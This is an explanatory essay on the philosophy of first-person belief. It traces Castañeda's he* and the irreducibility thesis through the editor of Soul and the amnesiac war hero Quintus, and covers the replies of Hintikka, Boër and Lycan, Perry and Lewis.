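# Castañeda's amnesiac war hero and the irreducibility of first-person belief

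## What did Castañeda's story of the editor of Soul show?

The sentence "The editor of *Soul* believes that he is a millionaire" has two readings, even when "he" refers to the editor. On the first, the editor has a belief he would express as "I am a millionaire". On the second, he believes of a certain man that he is a millionaire, and that man is in fact the editor, whether or not the editor realizes it. A speaker can specify the first reading by saying "he himself".

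A belief about oneself that one would express with "I" is called a belief *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". In the 1960s the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda argued that such beliefs are different from ordinary beliefs about a person who happens to be the believer. Castañeda taught at Indiana University, founded the journal *Noûs* and died in 1991. In *Thought, Language, and Ontology*, a volume of essays by his former students, Orilia and Rapaport list his theory of pronouns like "he himself" first among his lasting contributions. He set out the theory in "'He': A Study in the Logic of Self-Consciousness" (1966), which relies heavily on an example about the editor of a magazine called *Soul*.

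### Substitution in reports of belief

The argument tests whether a true sentence can become false when one expression in it is replaced with another that refers to the same thing. Suppose the editor of *Soul* is named Gaskon. If the editor of *Soul* is bald, then Gaskon is bald. But the same substitution can make a true report of belief false. Suppose a subscriber has heard that the editor of *Soul* is rich, and also knows Gaskon slightly, as the shabby man upstairs. She believes that the editor of *Soul* is rich, but not that Gaskon is rich. Her logic is not at fault, because she has two ways of thinking of one man and does not know that he is the same man. The truth of a report of her belief depends partly on which way she is using.

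That is belief *de dicto*: belief that a proposition is true, where it matters how the believer describes the proposition's subject. But one can also say, more loosely, that the subscriber believes *of* Gaskon that he is rich. This reports a belief *de re*, a belief about a particular thing, and leaves open how she thinks of him. Replacing "Gaskon" with another term for him then doesn't change whether the report is true. As Shigeta (2010) points out in *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'*, knowing of Gaskon that he is a millionaire is the same as knowing it of the editor of *Soul*.

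Belief *de se* seems to belong under one of these headings. Castañeda used the editor story mainly to argue against the *de dicto* option, on which "he himself" is short for some name or description of the believer.

### The man who does not know his own job

Feit and Capone (2013), in *The Problem of De Se Attitudes*, quote the 1966 version. On January 15, 1965, a man has just become editor of *Soul* but does not yet know it. He has read a will in which an eccentric businessman leaves several millions to whoever is editor on that day. So he believes that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire, but he does not believe that he himself is one. In Shigeta's retelling, which mainly follows Castañeda's 1968 paper on the same subject, the board appoints the man in a closed meeting, and he reads about the bequest, now two million dollars, in a newspaper.

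The story also works in reverse. If the editor of *Soul* knows that he is rich but thinks that a poor man has the job, he believes that he himself is a millionaire but does not believe that the editor of *Soul* is. The supposed editor is "poverty-stricken Richard Penniless" in Castañeda's 1966 version and penniless Dr Jones in Shigeta's.

The editor does not know that he has the job, but his memory is fine. The amnesiac is a different character, a war hero called Quintus, from the 1968 paper. Readers understandably confuse the two, because memory loss is a convenient way to produce the same kind of ignorance. Feit and Capone, for example, begin with an amnesic Barack Obama, who sees a tall man in a photograph, reads in the caption that the man is Barack Obama, and does not realise that he himself is tall.

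If "he himself" were short for "the editor of *Soul*", the two reports would be true in exactly the same circumstances, so a single mismatch is enough to refute that claim. The second mismatch also rules out some weaker claims. The unaware editor can believe that the editor is rich without believing that he himself is, so the belief about the editor is not enough for the belief about himself. The man who thinks Dr Jones has the job can believe that he himself is rich without believing that the editor is, so the belief about himself can't be the belief about the editor plus something else.

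The same pair of stories can be told with almost any description in place of "the editor of Soul", because a man can fit almost any description without realising that he does. The natural repair is to add that he does realise it, but this brings back "he himself": he believes that the editor is a millionaire, and he believes that *he himself* is the editor. Castañeda saw this in 1966. *The validity of indexical arguments* (Elkatip, 1996) quotes a passage in which he has a speaker called Privatus replace "I" with his own name, and observes that Privatus can do this only by also thinking "I am Privatus".

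In connection with a later example of John Perry's, Feit and Capone consider a stronger candidate, a description based on one of the believer's own experiences, such as "the person having this headache". It is hard to imagine the editor failing to know that he is that person. The description is still not equivalent to "I", though, because he can think "I am a millionaire" without identifying himself as the owner of any particular experience.

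### Names, pointing and "I"

A proper name cannot replace "he himself" any more than a description can. Showing this takes a stranger story, because people usually know their own names, so here Shigeta does bring in amnesia. Gaskon has forgotten that he is Gaskon. If he knows that he owns an enormous fortune, he knows that he himself is a millionaire but not that Gaskon is. If instead he hears that Gaskon has come into money, and still thinks that he himself is poor, he knows that Gaskon is a millionaire but not that he himself is.

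Suppose Privatus points at Gaskon and says "Gaskon knows that this man is a millionaire". Gaskon may not realize that he is the man Privatus means. The same problem can arise when the believer is the one who picks out the man. In an example from the 1966 paper, the editor knows something about the man whose picture lies on a certain table, but does not know that he is that man. As Feit and Capone fill out the scene, he would look at the picture and agree to "This man is a millionaire", but not to "I am a millionaire".

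The photograph also counts against the *de re* option, at least in its simple form. The editor has a belief about a man who is in fact himself, but he lacks the corresponding first-person belief. Castañeda later debated with the logician Jaakko Hintikka whether a more demanding kind of *de re* belief would be enough, with Quintus as the test case.

The remaining candidate is "I" itself. Kapitan (1999), in *Quasi-Indexical Attitudes*, gives the example of a department chair who announces "I am upset about the Dean's report". A colleague who reports this as "The Chair said that I am upset" changes who is said to be upset. "The Chair said that the Chair is upset" identifies the right person but loses the first-person point of view. Direct quotation keeps both, but it does not help with beliefs that people are not disposed to voice. Carl Ginet proposed to explain "he himself" through the sentence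 "I am so-and-so". According to Elkatip, Castañeda made a related objection, that a creature can believe something of itself without there being any such sentence, or any such word as "I".

These failures led to the irreducibility thesis, that no name, description, demonstrative, ordinary indexical or quantifier, and no combination of them, gives the meaning of "he himself" in a report of belief *de se*. An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, when or where; a *demonstrative* is a pointing word such as "this"; a *quantifier* is an expression such as "someone" or "everyone". Feit and Capone quote the 1968 wording, that these uses are "unanalyzable; they constitute a peculiar and irreducible mechanism of reference to persons". They add that when one report is embedded in another, some uses of "he himself" can be analyzed, but only in terms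 of other uses that cannot. Not everyone accepted the thesis, and Boër and Lycan (1980) tried to overturn it in *Who, Me?*.

### he* and the quasi-indicator

Because "he" is ambiguous and "he himself" is clumsy, Castañeda invented the sign *he\** for reporting what someone thinks about himself as "I". "The editor of *Soul* believes that he\* is a millionaire" has only the *de se* reading, on which the editor would express his belief as "I am a millionaire".

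Shigeta explains the odd grammar of he\* by comparing two of Privatus's remarks. When Privatus says "Anthony knows that I am a millionaire", he uses "I" to refer to himself from his own standpoint. When he says "The editor of *Soul* knows that he\* is a millionaire", he makes no first-person reference of his own but attributes one to the editor, who would say "I" where Privatus says he\*. The word occurs inside a clause that reports somebody's thought or speech, and it gets its reference from an antecedent outside that clause, here "the editor of *Soul*". Castañeda called indexicals and demonstratives "indicators", so he called he\* a *quasi-indicator*, a word that a speaker uses to attribute an indexical thought to someone else. Kapitan adds that a quasi-indicator is not itself an indexical, that it expresses something different people can share and repeat, and that it works more like a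 variable tied to its antecedent than like a name.

According to a passage of the 1966 paper that Feit and Capone quote, Privatus's report need not credit the editor with any way of referring to himself beyond the ability to use "I" or to be conscious of himself. The report can therefore be true even if the editor is wrong about his own job, name and face.

One consequence is that "X knows that" cannot always be dropped from a true report to leave a true statement, which looks like a technicality but has caused a good deal of worry. Knowledge, unlike belief, requires truth, so anyone who accepts "Privatus knows that it is raining" can assert "It is raining". But dropping "The editor of *Soul* knows that" from "The editor of *Soul* knows that he\* is a millionaire" leaves "He\* is a millionaire", which is not a statement, because he\* has lost the antecedent that gave it a reference and the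 verb that made it a report of first-person thought. If Privatus says "He is a millionaire", he is using the ordinary pronoun. Castañeda built the restriction into his 1966 laws for he\*. By Elkatip's paraphrase, a sentence with he\* outside such a report is incomplete, and one may not pass from "X knows that p" to "p" when "p" contains he\*.

Privatus may infer that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire. That is true, but it is not what the editor knows. He thinks that Dr Jones is the editor, so he would deny that the editor is a millionaire.

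Varnier (2017), in *Reflections on Quasi-Indexicals, Self-Reference and Self-Knowledge*, calls this the non-detachment problem. On the classical definition, knowing that p requires that p be true and that one believe it with justification. If nobody can state p by itself, it is unclear what the truth condition applies to. Varnier thinks that either the definition fails for self-knowledge or some of what we know about ourselves cannot be expressed as a complete statement.

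This seems to infer too much from the grammar. "She has won" cannot be detached from "Every winner knows that she has won" either, and few people would think that threatens the definition of knowledge. Kapitan's comparison with variables suggests the same explanation for he\*. The report about the editor is also still false unless the editor is a millionaire, so knowledge still requires truth. The example does support the narrower claim that the free-standing sentence stating the fact about the editor leaves out how the editor thinks of it.

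### Geach's precedent

Castañeda had a predecessor in the British philosopher Peter Geach, who asked in 1957 what belief we attribute to several people when we say that each believes that he himself is clever. Feit and Capone explain that it cannot be a single proposition, on the usual understanding of propositions, because each man's belief is about a different man. Yet there seems to be something they all believe.

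Geach also supplied a pattern of inferences, which Elkatip sets out and for which Castañeda gave him credit. Let *a* and *b* be the same person, and let *F* be any property:

- If *b* believes that *b* is F, then *a* believes that *b* is F.
- It does not follow that *a* believes that *a* is F.
- If *b* believes that he himself is F, then *a* believes that he himself is F.

Let *a* be "the editor of *Soul*" and *b* be "Gaskon". Replacing one name for the believer with the other keeps the report true if the name is outside the reported belief, but can make it false if the name is inside. "He himself" leaves no name inside to replace, and the pronoun refers back to whatever expression now picks out the believer. So Geach had already treated "he himself" as behaving unlike a name. Castañeda added the notation and argued case by case that no other expression can replace it.

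### Is it only Frege's problem, or only psychology?

The editor's case resembles Gottlob Frege's much older puzzle about how a person can believe something of the morning star and not of the evening star, though both are Venus. Frege's puzzle had already shown that substitution can fail in reports of belief. In the usual Frege case, though, one can correct the report by finding the name or description that the believer has in mind. The subscriber thinks of Gaskon as the editor of *Soul*, and once we say so, we have reported her belief. Castañeda added that no such description can be found for the man who thinks "I am a millionaire". Wayne Davis, whose essay Feit and Capone summarise, treats the problem of "I" as an instance of Frege's, but he does not need to deny Castañeda's point, since on his own account "I" expresses a special self-concept.

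C. J. F. Williams raised a more technical objection, which Elkatip reports. Williams argued that "The editor of *Soul* thinks that he is a rich man" does imply that the editor thinks the editor rich, if the sentence means that exactly one man is editor and that the editor thinks this man rich. The implication holds if the second "the editor" is read *de re*, as specifying whom the belief is about and not how the editor thinks of him. But Castañeda's counterexample concerned the *de dicto* reading, so Williams's rewording does not refute it.

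Elkatip's own, more fundamental objection is that Castañeda sets out to study the logic of certain sentences but keeps mixing in the psychology of self-knowledge. Whether the swaps preserve truth depends on what the storyteller has the man believe about himself. Castañeda also considers only clauses inside reports, and so avoids sentences such as "I am not a person", which are not obviously contradictory and are hard to reconcile with the idea that "I" always refers to a self. Elkatip concludes that the 1966 argument was probably invalid.

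The best answer is that a counterexample has to involve whatever the sentences are about. One sentence fails to entail another if there is a possible situation in which the first is true and the second false. When the sentences report beliefs, that situation will include beliefs, just as a counterexample in geometry will include figures. The step from the situation to the failure of entailment requires only logic, not a theory of how people know themselves, and it would be valid even if no editor had ever been in such a situation.

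Elkatip also attacks Geach's pattern directly, with a thought experiment in which *a* and *b* are half-brains from two people, transplanted into one body but not communicating with each other. Elkatip suggests that they would count as one person, yet one half would know things that the other did not, so the first and third lines of the pattern would fail. But if *a* and *b* differ in what they believe, they are not the same believer, so the assumption that *a* is *b* was false from the start, and the case is a puzzle about how to count persons.

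Elkatip seems to be right about Castañeda's case against reading he\* as "this body". The 1966 paper rejects that reading largely on the ground that nobody thinks of a mere body as a millionaire. A physicalist, who holds that a person is a body, has no reason to accept this premise. Castañeda could have given a better argument, because he also allowed that all bodily sensation could stop at times. A man in that condition would have no felt body to single out as "this", but it seems he could still think that he was a millionaire.

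## Can someone know who the war hero is without knowing that he himself is the hero?

The story of the editor of *Soul* counts against the proposal that "he himself" is short for a name or description. It is weaker evidence against a more careful proposal, that a belief about oneself is a *de re* belief about the person one is, provided that one knows well enough who that person is. The editor may not meet this condition, because he may know very little about the holder of the job except that he is rich. Castañeda needed an example of someone who knew a great deal about a man without realizing that he himself was that man. He gave one in "On the Logic of Attributions of Self-Knowledge to Others" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1968).

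### Quintus loses his memory twice

A man named Quintus arrives unconscious at a military tent and wakes with amnesia. He becomes a war hero over the next few months, then gets lost in combat and forgets his whole time in the army. In Shigeta's retelling, Quintus later studies everything written about the hero and finds that the hero is the only person ever to have suffered a hundred wounds in battle. Fascinated, and moved by a drive he does not understand, he writes the most authoritative biography of the hero without knowing that he is writing about himself.

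Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, finds Castañeda's order of events puzzling. In Perry's own version, a soldier called Elwood Fritchey performs the heroic deeds and then loses his memory. Perry suspects that Castañeda had this order in mind, but allows that he may be missing something. The sentence he quotes makes sense, however, if Quintus loses his memory twice, once before the heroism and once after. The argument needs only the second loss, which removes the heroic deeds from his memory. Castañeda may have added the first so that Quintus's ignorance would last, since a hero who could not tell his comrades where he came from would leave no records leading back to his earlier life.

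A man with a hundred scars might come to suspect that he himself is the hero, but the biography does not contain that thought.

### Hintikka's analysis

Castañeda was arguing against the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) treated "a knows that" as an operator in a formal logic. "Kₐ(p)" means that a knows that p, and it is true when p holds in every possible situation compatible with what a knows. "∃x" means "there is someone, x, such that".

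The order of K and ∃x matters. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) recounts how Hintikka contrasted K∃x(b = x) with ∃xK(b = x). Suppose b is the murderer and the knower is a detective. The first formula requires only that the detective know that someone is the murderer. The second, which was Hintikka's formula for knowing *who* b is, requires a particular person whom the detective knows to be the murderer. "The murderer" must then pick out the same person in every situation compatible with what the detective knows.

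Hintikka then proposed to analyse he\* in the same way. In the notation that Shigeta takes over from Castañeda, "a knows that he\* is F" becomes:

∃x (x = a & Kₐ(x is F))

In words, there is a person x who is in fact a, and a knows that x is F. The clause "x = a" is outside the operator, so a does not have to know it. Inside the operator there is no he\* and no name for a, so if the analysis is right, Castañeda's special pronoun is unnecessary. Hintikka suggested that the formula ∃xKₐ(x is F) could mean either that a knows who is F, or that there is a person known to a whom a knows to be F. Both readings require more than an ordinary report of belief *de re*, which leaves open how well the believer can identify the person.

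Quintus seems to meet the demand. There is a person who is the war hero, and the war hero (Quintus) knows that this person suffered a hundred wounds. Castañeda thought that the biographer would meet almost any ordinary standard for knowing who somebody is "much better than most people". Yet Quintus does not know that he\* suffered a hundred wounds, so the formula is true while the sentence it was supposed to analyse is false.

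The case is also a problem for how Hintikka applied knowing who to the principle that whoever knows something knows that he knows it. According to *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019), he held that "if c knows that p, then c knows that c knows that p" is intuitively valid only if c knows who c is, a condition he expressed with his formula for knowing who. Suppose Quintus knows that it is raining. He does not know that the war hero knows this, because for all he can tell the hero is dead. If Castañeda is right that Quintus knows who the hero is, the condition is met but the principle still fails.

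### Can Quintus find the hero?

Hintikka replied in 1967 that Castañeda's standard for knowing who someone is was too low, because it allowed one to know who the hero is "without being able to locate him in the actual world". Hintikka thought his own analysis would hold if the knower could say of an actual flesh-and-blood individual that he is the hero.

The question is reasonable, because a historian who has written eight hundred pages about a man but wouldn't recognize him in the street lacks something we often expect of knowing who someone is. *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020) notes that "know who" has several meanings in English, and Hintikka later argued that an answer to a "who" question is conclusive only if the questioner also knows who the person named is.

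Castañeda answered that Quintus passes the stricter test too. By studying the hero's exploits, Quintus can now say of a flesh-and-blood individual that this individual is the war hero. This answer is rather quick, because Hintikka presumably wanted more than an ability to talk about the right man. But an amnesiac can have much more than that. Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, imagines an amnesiac John Perry sitting in an airport when a loudspeaker calls John Perry to the counter at Gate 27A. He stays in his seat. A stranger then tells him that John Perry is a philosopher with a white beard who is sitting near 27A. He still does not get up, even though he now knows where John Perry is to within a few seats.

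Hintikka could tighten the standard again by requiring Quintus to place the hero in relation to himself. The correct answer would then be something like "he is the man standing exactly where I am", and Quintus would have to know already that he\* is the hero to give it. So a standard strict enough that Quintus fails it seems to include the knowledge that the formula was meant to analyse.

In *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, David Lewis (1983) found a related gap in Hintikka's account of identification by acquaintance. The account counts people in different possible situations as the same person if they are related in the same way to the knower. For instance, the man I see in front of me in one situation counts as the same man I see in front of me in another. Lewis pointed out that this works only if one can already say which person in each situation is the knower, and neither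 acquaintance nor description can settle that.

Shigeta thinks Castañeda was right about Quintus but that Hintikka's standard is too vague for the answer to be conclusive, since Hintikka could always add another condition. Shigeta therefore gives Quintus as much information as possible. Mobile cameras follow Quintus everywhere, and a daily newspaper, the *Quintus Times*, reports everything he does. Quintus reads it and learns every fact about Quintus, including the amnesia, the heroism and the biography. But nearly everything he believes about his own past is false.

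The obvious difficulty is that Quintus ought to notice how much he resembles the hero. Van Leeuwen's amnesiac does work out who he is, because too much of what he learns about John Perry matches what he notices about himself. For example, he feels a beard on his chin and sees in the window that it is white. Shigeta rules this out by giving Quintus a very odd memory. Quintus knows what he\* is doing while he does it, but his memory of it soon becomes false, so by the time he reads about what he did, he remembers doing something else. He retains everything he has read in the paper. Shigeta admits that nobody could really be like this and compares the case to Lewis's story of two all-knowing gods. His argument requires only that the description contain no contradiction, and it does not seem to contain one.

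The story depends on the delay in publication. If the cameras broadcast live, Quintus could raise his arm and see whose arm goes up, a test that Perry attributes to Wittgenstein. But the test would not supply anything missing from the newspaper's coverage. The next day's edition would also report that Quintus had raised his arm, and by then Quintus could read this and still not know who he was.

### Self-knowledge without a name

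Hintikka's analysis also needs the opposite implication, that whenever someone knows that he\* is F, there is a person, in fact himself, whom he knows to be F. In 1968 Castañeda granted that this is true in a sense. If the hero knows that he\* suffered a hundred wounds, then there is a person known to the hero, namely the hero, whom he knows to have suffered them.

The concession would be a problem for Castañeda if ordinary logic's rule for introducing names applied inside reports of knowledge. Under that rule, if something is F, one may give it a name, say *h*, and reason from "*h* is F". The editor of *Soul* could then not know that he\* is a millionaire without knowing that Gaskon is one, so he could not be ignorant of his own name. But Castañeda agreed with Hintikka that one cannot introduce names in this way inside a report of knowledge. Doing so would amount to claiming that the editor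 knows the man under that name, which Castañeda called "outrageous".

Castañeda argued instead that the implication leads to a contradiction within Hintikka's own system. The system has a rule that if a knows who b is and who c is, and b is in fact c, then a knows that b is c. Castañeda did not spell out the derivation, but Shigeta reconstructs it. The man in the reconstruction knows about his wounds but not about his book, the reverse of the original Quintus.

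1. The hero knows that he\* suffered a hundred wounds. By the implication, he knows who the man with the hundred wounds is, and so knows who the hero is.
2. He also knows who the hero's biographer is, but he does not know that the biographer suffered a hundred wounds.
3. The hero is in fact the biographer.
4. By Hintikka's rule, he therefore knows that the hero is the biographer.
5. So he knows that the biographer suffered a hundred wounds, which contradicts step 2.

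Shigeta objects that the contradiction has nothing to do with he\*. Let b be Hesperus and c be Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star of Frege's puzzle. People can know, by any ordinary standard, which heavenly body each of these is without knowing that they are the same one, but the rule implies that they must know it, so the rule is at fault. Someone who did have the powers the rule requires would always recognise when two names referred to the same thing. A hero with those powers would know that he was the biographer, so step 2 would be false and no contradiction would follow. Castañeda had made a similar complaint in a 1964 review, where he wrote that Hintikka's "know" and "believe" were so strong that probably no human being knows or believes anything in those senses.

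Shigeta seems to be right, although the rule is less arbitrary than the example makes it look. Suppose that "the hero" refers to the same person in every situation compatible with what a man knows, and that "the biographer" also refers to a single person across those situations. The actual situation is one of them, so if the two expressions refer to the same person there, they do so in all of them, and the man knows that the hero is the biographer. Dropping the rule therefore requires allowing more than one way of counting people in different situations as the same.

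Shigeta prefers to attack the implication that Castañeda conceded. He takes x to range over expressions that single out one person, such as "Quintus", "the war hero" and "the biographer". "There is a person whom he knows to be a millionaire" then amounts to a long list of alternatives: he knows that Quintus is a millionaire, or he knows that the war hero is, and so on. A man could know that he\* is a millionaire even if every item on the list is false, because he has temporarily forgotten all the expressions that apply to him or thinks they apply to someone else. The example has to be about being a millionaire because "the man with the hundred wounds" also singles the hero out, and even a forgetful hero knows, trivially, that the man with the hundred wounds has a hundred wounds.

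So a person can know something about himself without knowing any name or description that singles him out. It is less clear that this refutes Hintikka, whose variable ranged over people, not expressions for them. Earlier in the same article, Shigeta says it seems evident that if Gaskon knows that he\* is a millionaire, then he knows *of* Gaskon that he is a millionaire. On that understanding, a man who wakes in the dark with no memory and a headache knows something about a particular person, and Castañeda was probably right to concede the point. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because an analysis has to hold in both directions and Quintus is a counterexample to one of them.

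### Is "he himself" only a matter of emphasis?

Boër and Lycan tried a different way to do without the irreducibility thesis. They argued that we need to assume only that people have genuine *de re* attitudes toward ordinary objects and that English sentences have logical forms. Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* quotes their claim that "attitudes de se are simply attitudes de their owners". On this view, to believe that he\* is the hero is to believe, of the man one happens to be, that he is the hero. They complained that Castañeda's he\* is a "surd", a device that behaves like nothing else in the semantics of English.

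Boër and Lycan explained the apparent difference as pragmatic, a matter of what people convey by using a sentence rather than what makes it true. If I say that Anna ate some of the biscuits, you will gather that she left a few, but my sentence is still true if she ate them all. On this view, "Quintus believes that he himself suffered a hundred wounds" should be true, since Quintus believes this of a man who is in fact him. They would presumably say that it sounds false because it leads hearers to expect Quintus to say "I suffered a hundred wounds", which he would not.

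The view has the advantage of removing the worry about what the editor of *Soul* knows when he knows that he\* is a millionaire. On this view, what he knows is just that a certain man is a millionaire, and anybody can state that.

The idea that a sentence merely conveys the first-person reading, rather than having it as part of its meaning, fits "he" better than "he himself". A speaker can usually cancel what a sentence merely conveys, as in "Anna ate some of the biscuits, in fact all of them". With "he", one can perhaps say "Quintus believes that he suffered a hundred wounds, though he doesn't realise that he is the man in question". But "Quintus believes that he himself suffered a hundred wounds, though he has no idea that he did" sounds like a contradiction, which suggests that the first-person reading is part of what "he himself" means.

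Boër and Lycan could instead deny that Quintus has a genuine *de re* belief about the hero, because he has only read about him. A self-aware hero would then have a *de re* belief that Quintus lacks, and they could explain the difference without he\*. A case that Shigeta adapts from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe blocks this reply. Everyone in a certain community has his own letter on his chest and back, where he cannot see it, and the letter A on the inside of his wrists. In Shigeta's version, these people can think of themselves as "I", but they have no sense of which body they are moving. G sees that a person with an A on his wrist is making a mess in a shop, and that person is G himself. He is looking straight at the man, so he has a genuine *de re* belief about him, but he still does not know that he\* is making a mess.

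Shigeta also concludes that "I" does not refer to anyone, since no referring expression can replace it. This does not follow, because "Gaskon" cannot replace "the editor of *Soul*" in a report of what somebody believes, even though both refer to Gaskon.

Castañeda replied to Boër and Lycan in a 1986 volume on his work, but their exchange was apparently not about the war hero. Their chapter, *Castañeda's theory of knowing*, examines his general account of knowledge, and the part of his reply that Elkatip quotes is about scepticism. There he distinguishes everyday knowledge from a "transcendent" kind that takes almost nothing for granted beyond logical deduction. By that standard, he says, the sceptic is right about every claim to know except those of the *cogito*, Descartes's "I think".

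One could object to "Who, Me?" that Quintus can doubt that the war hero is thinking, since the hero may be dead, but cannot doubt that he\* is thinking. Boër and Lycan could answer that he has two ways of thinking about one man and that only one of them is immune to doubt. This answer relies on Ninan's distinction between the claim that first-person beliefs are special, for example in how people acquire them or how they lead people to act, and the claim that they create a special problem for theories of what belief is. A sceptic about the second claim can accept the first. Quintus would presumably apply for the hero's pension if he found out that he\* was the hero. The dispute is over whether he would then believe something new or only believe an old thing in a new way.

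## What does someone believe when he believes something of himself as "I"?

Suppose Quintus is lying in bed 4 of a hospital when he realizes that he himself is the war hero. He would put this as "I am the war hero", but it is hard to say what he has learned.

Castañeda thought Quintus had come to believe a new proposition. According to the American philosopher John Perry, Quintus believes what he believed before, but in a new way. David Lewis thought Quintus believes something new that is not a proposition.

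### Castañeda changes his mind

Castañeda first held that the words after "that" in a report with he\* express the same proposition that the believer would express with "I". If a nurse says "Quintus believes that he\* is happy", her words "he\* is happy" express the same proposition as Quintus's own "I am happy". Orilia and Rapaport call this the identity view. Castañeda gave it up after the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams challenged it in private letters, which were published in 1983. He came to hold that the nurse's words only *depict* what Quintus believes. They express a different proposition, the closest to his that anyone else can express.

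One reason to prefer the later view is that the nurse may know that Quintus knows that he\* is happy, and so can conclude that what he knows is true. If her own words express what he knows, then she seems to know it too, and this shared knowledge can't explain why he would say "I am happy" and she would not. Kapitan, who compares he\* to a variable, later made the idea of depiction more precise by marking the variable to show that Quintus thinks of the man in question as "I". The nurse can understand this way of thinking of someone, although she can't think of Quintus that way herself.

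This leaves open what Quintus's own proposition is about. Castañeda's answer was *guise theory*, which holds that we think about guises, roughly bundles of properties, and that an ordinary object is many guises bound together. "The war hero" and "the biographer" pick out different guises, so the "is" in "The war hero is the biographer" expresses a weaker relation than strict identity. When Quintus thinks "I", he thinks of a guise that his research never covered. Orilia and Rapaport, who admired the theory, admit that other philosophers have mostly criticized it. Colomina-Alminana (2026), in *Guises and Perspectives*, sketches a formal logic for it. That logic allows only true self-ascriptions, so it can't represent an amnesiac who wrongly thinks that he himself is a deserter.

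### The trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

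"I came to believe that I was making a mess" explains why Perry stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains it only if we assume that he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Perry called a word like "I" here an *essential indexical*, because the explanation fails if we replace it.

Perhaps "I" stands in for a description that the speaker has in mind, a different one on each occasion. Perry supposes that he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. This would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. Another problem, which is less clear in Castañeda's stories, is that the description could be wrong. Perry might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway was making a mess would then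 be false, but his belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true. An amnesiac may always be in this position, with several wrong descriptions of himself and no correct one available.

Gottlob Frege proposed that each person is presented to himself in a "particular and primitive way" that nobody else can grasp. What Quintus learns would then be a proposition that only Quintus can believe. Perry (1977) objected in *Frege on Demonstratives* that the same would have to hold for "now". A professor may believe all day that a meeting starts at noon and still be sitting in his office at noon, because he does not realize that it starts *now*. Frege would need a way of thinking of each moment that is available only at that moment. In 1979 Perry conceded that he could not refute such propositions. He himself believed only in the common world, but he wrote that they would suit someone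 who also believed in "myriads of private perspectives", and he referred the reader to Castañeda.

### Perry's amnesiacs

Perry's solution was to distinguish what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Suppose a bear is about to attack Perry. If he and a companion each think "A bear is about to attack me", they are in the same state and will both curl up and keep still, although their beliefs are about different people. If they both believe that the bear is about to attack Perry, they believe the same thing, but Perry curls up and his companion runs for help. How people act therefore depends on the state they are in.

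Perry adapted this distinction from David Kaplan's theory of indexicals. As Braun (2001), in *Indexicals*, explains it, an indexical has two kinds of meaning. Its *character* is the fixed meaning that any competent speaker knows. Its *content* is what it contributes on a particular occasion. When John and Mary both say "I am hungry", the character is the same, but John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. Formally, a character is a function from contexts to contents:

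"I am hungry", said by *a* at time *t* → the proposition that *a* is hungry at *t*

Belief states, for Perry, are like characters, and the things people believe are like contents.

On this account, Quintus believed all along, of a man who was in fact himself, that he was the war hero. Now he is also in the state he would express with "I am the war hero". This explains how he could have been so wrong without being illogical, though it may seem a disappointing account of a great discovery. While writing the biography, he believed that the hero had fought bravely, and he presumably also thought "I have never fought in a battle". These beliefs contradict each other, because they are about the same man. But he would have been illogical only if he had accepted a sentence and its negation in the same context, and he never did.

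Perry's 1977 paper also describes an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five on the sixth floor." Lingens is much like Quintus, except that he only reads his biography and is also lost.

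Elwood Fritchey, the soldier in Perry's 2023 version of the war hero story, wakes in a military hospital. Nobody can identify him, because the army wrongly recorded his eyes as brown, and he can't find himself on a list of the soldiers who fought in the battle. But when a nurse brings food, he says "Good, I am hungry", and he knows whose hunger it is and whose mouth the food should go into. Perry calls what Elwood learns in this way *primitive self-knowledge*, and compares it to a folder that Elwood has been filling since he arrived. If he reads on the list that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska, he learns a fact about himself, but it doesn't go into the folder.

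Perry concludes that we know who we are only relative to a group of people we can identify in some way. Elwood knows which person in the room he is, but not which name on the list is his. Perry knows which entry in the phone book is his, but could not find himself on a list of retired Stanford professors that gave only their university ID numbers. Similarly, Quintus knew which soldier in the army's records was the hero, but not which of the people in front of him was, which helps explain why Castañeda and Hintikka could not agree about whether Quintus knew who the hero was.

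### Lewis's two gods

In Perry's account, the object of a belief does not explain what the believer does. Lewis thought that we assign objects to beliefs mainly to explain behaviour, so he looked for an object that could explain it.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and a property as the set of possible individuals that have it. For example, the proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of worlds where it does. Lewis proposes that to believe something is always to ascribe a property to oneself. When Quintus thinks "I am the war hero", he ascribes to himself the property of being the war hero.

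Lewis used a story about two gods to argue that propositions do not capture everything one can know. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows which possible world he inhabits, so each knows every true proposition, yet neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, because he already knew every true one. Lewis adapted the case to Castañeda's other example by making the god on the tallest mountain the editor of *Soul* and a millionaire, while the other god is not a millionaire. The editor then knows that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire but does not know whether he himself is one.

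Lewis did not think that science therefore misdescribes the world. A portable map does not misrepresent the countryside just because it has no dot for "location of this map".

A *centred world* is a convenient way to describe what the gods don't know. It is a possible world together with an individual in it at a time. Lewis took the idea from W. V. Quine, who had wondered what a cat being chased by a dog wants when it wants to be on a roof. If a world contains two similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, the cat wants the world centred on the cat on the roof, rather than just wanting that world to be actual. Each god likewise has one world left to consider but two centres in it. Finding out which god he is would rule out one centre without ruling out any world.

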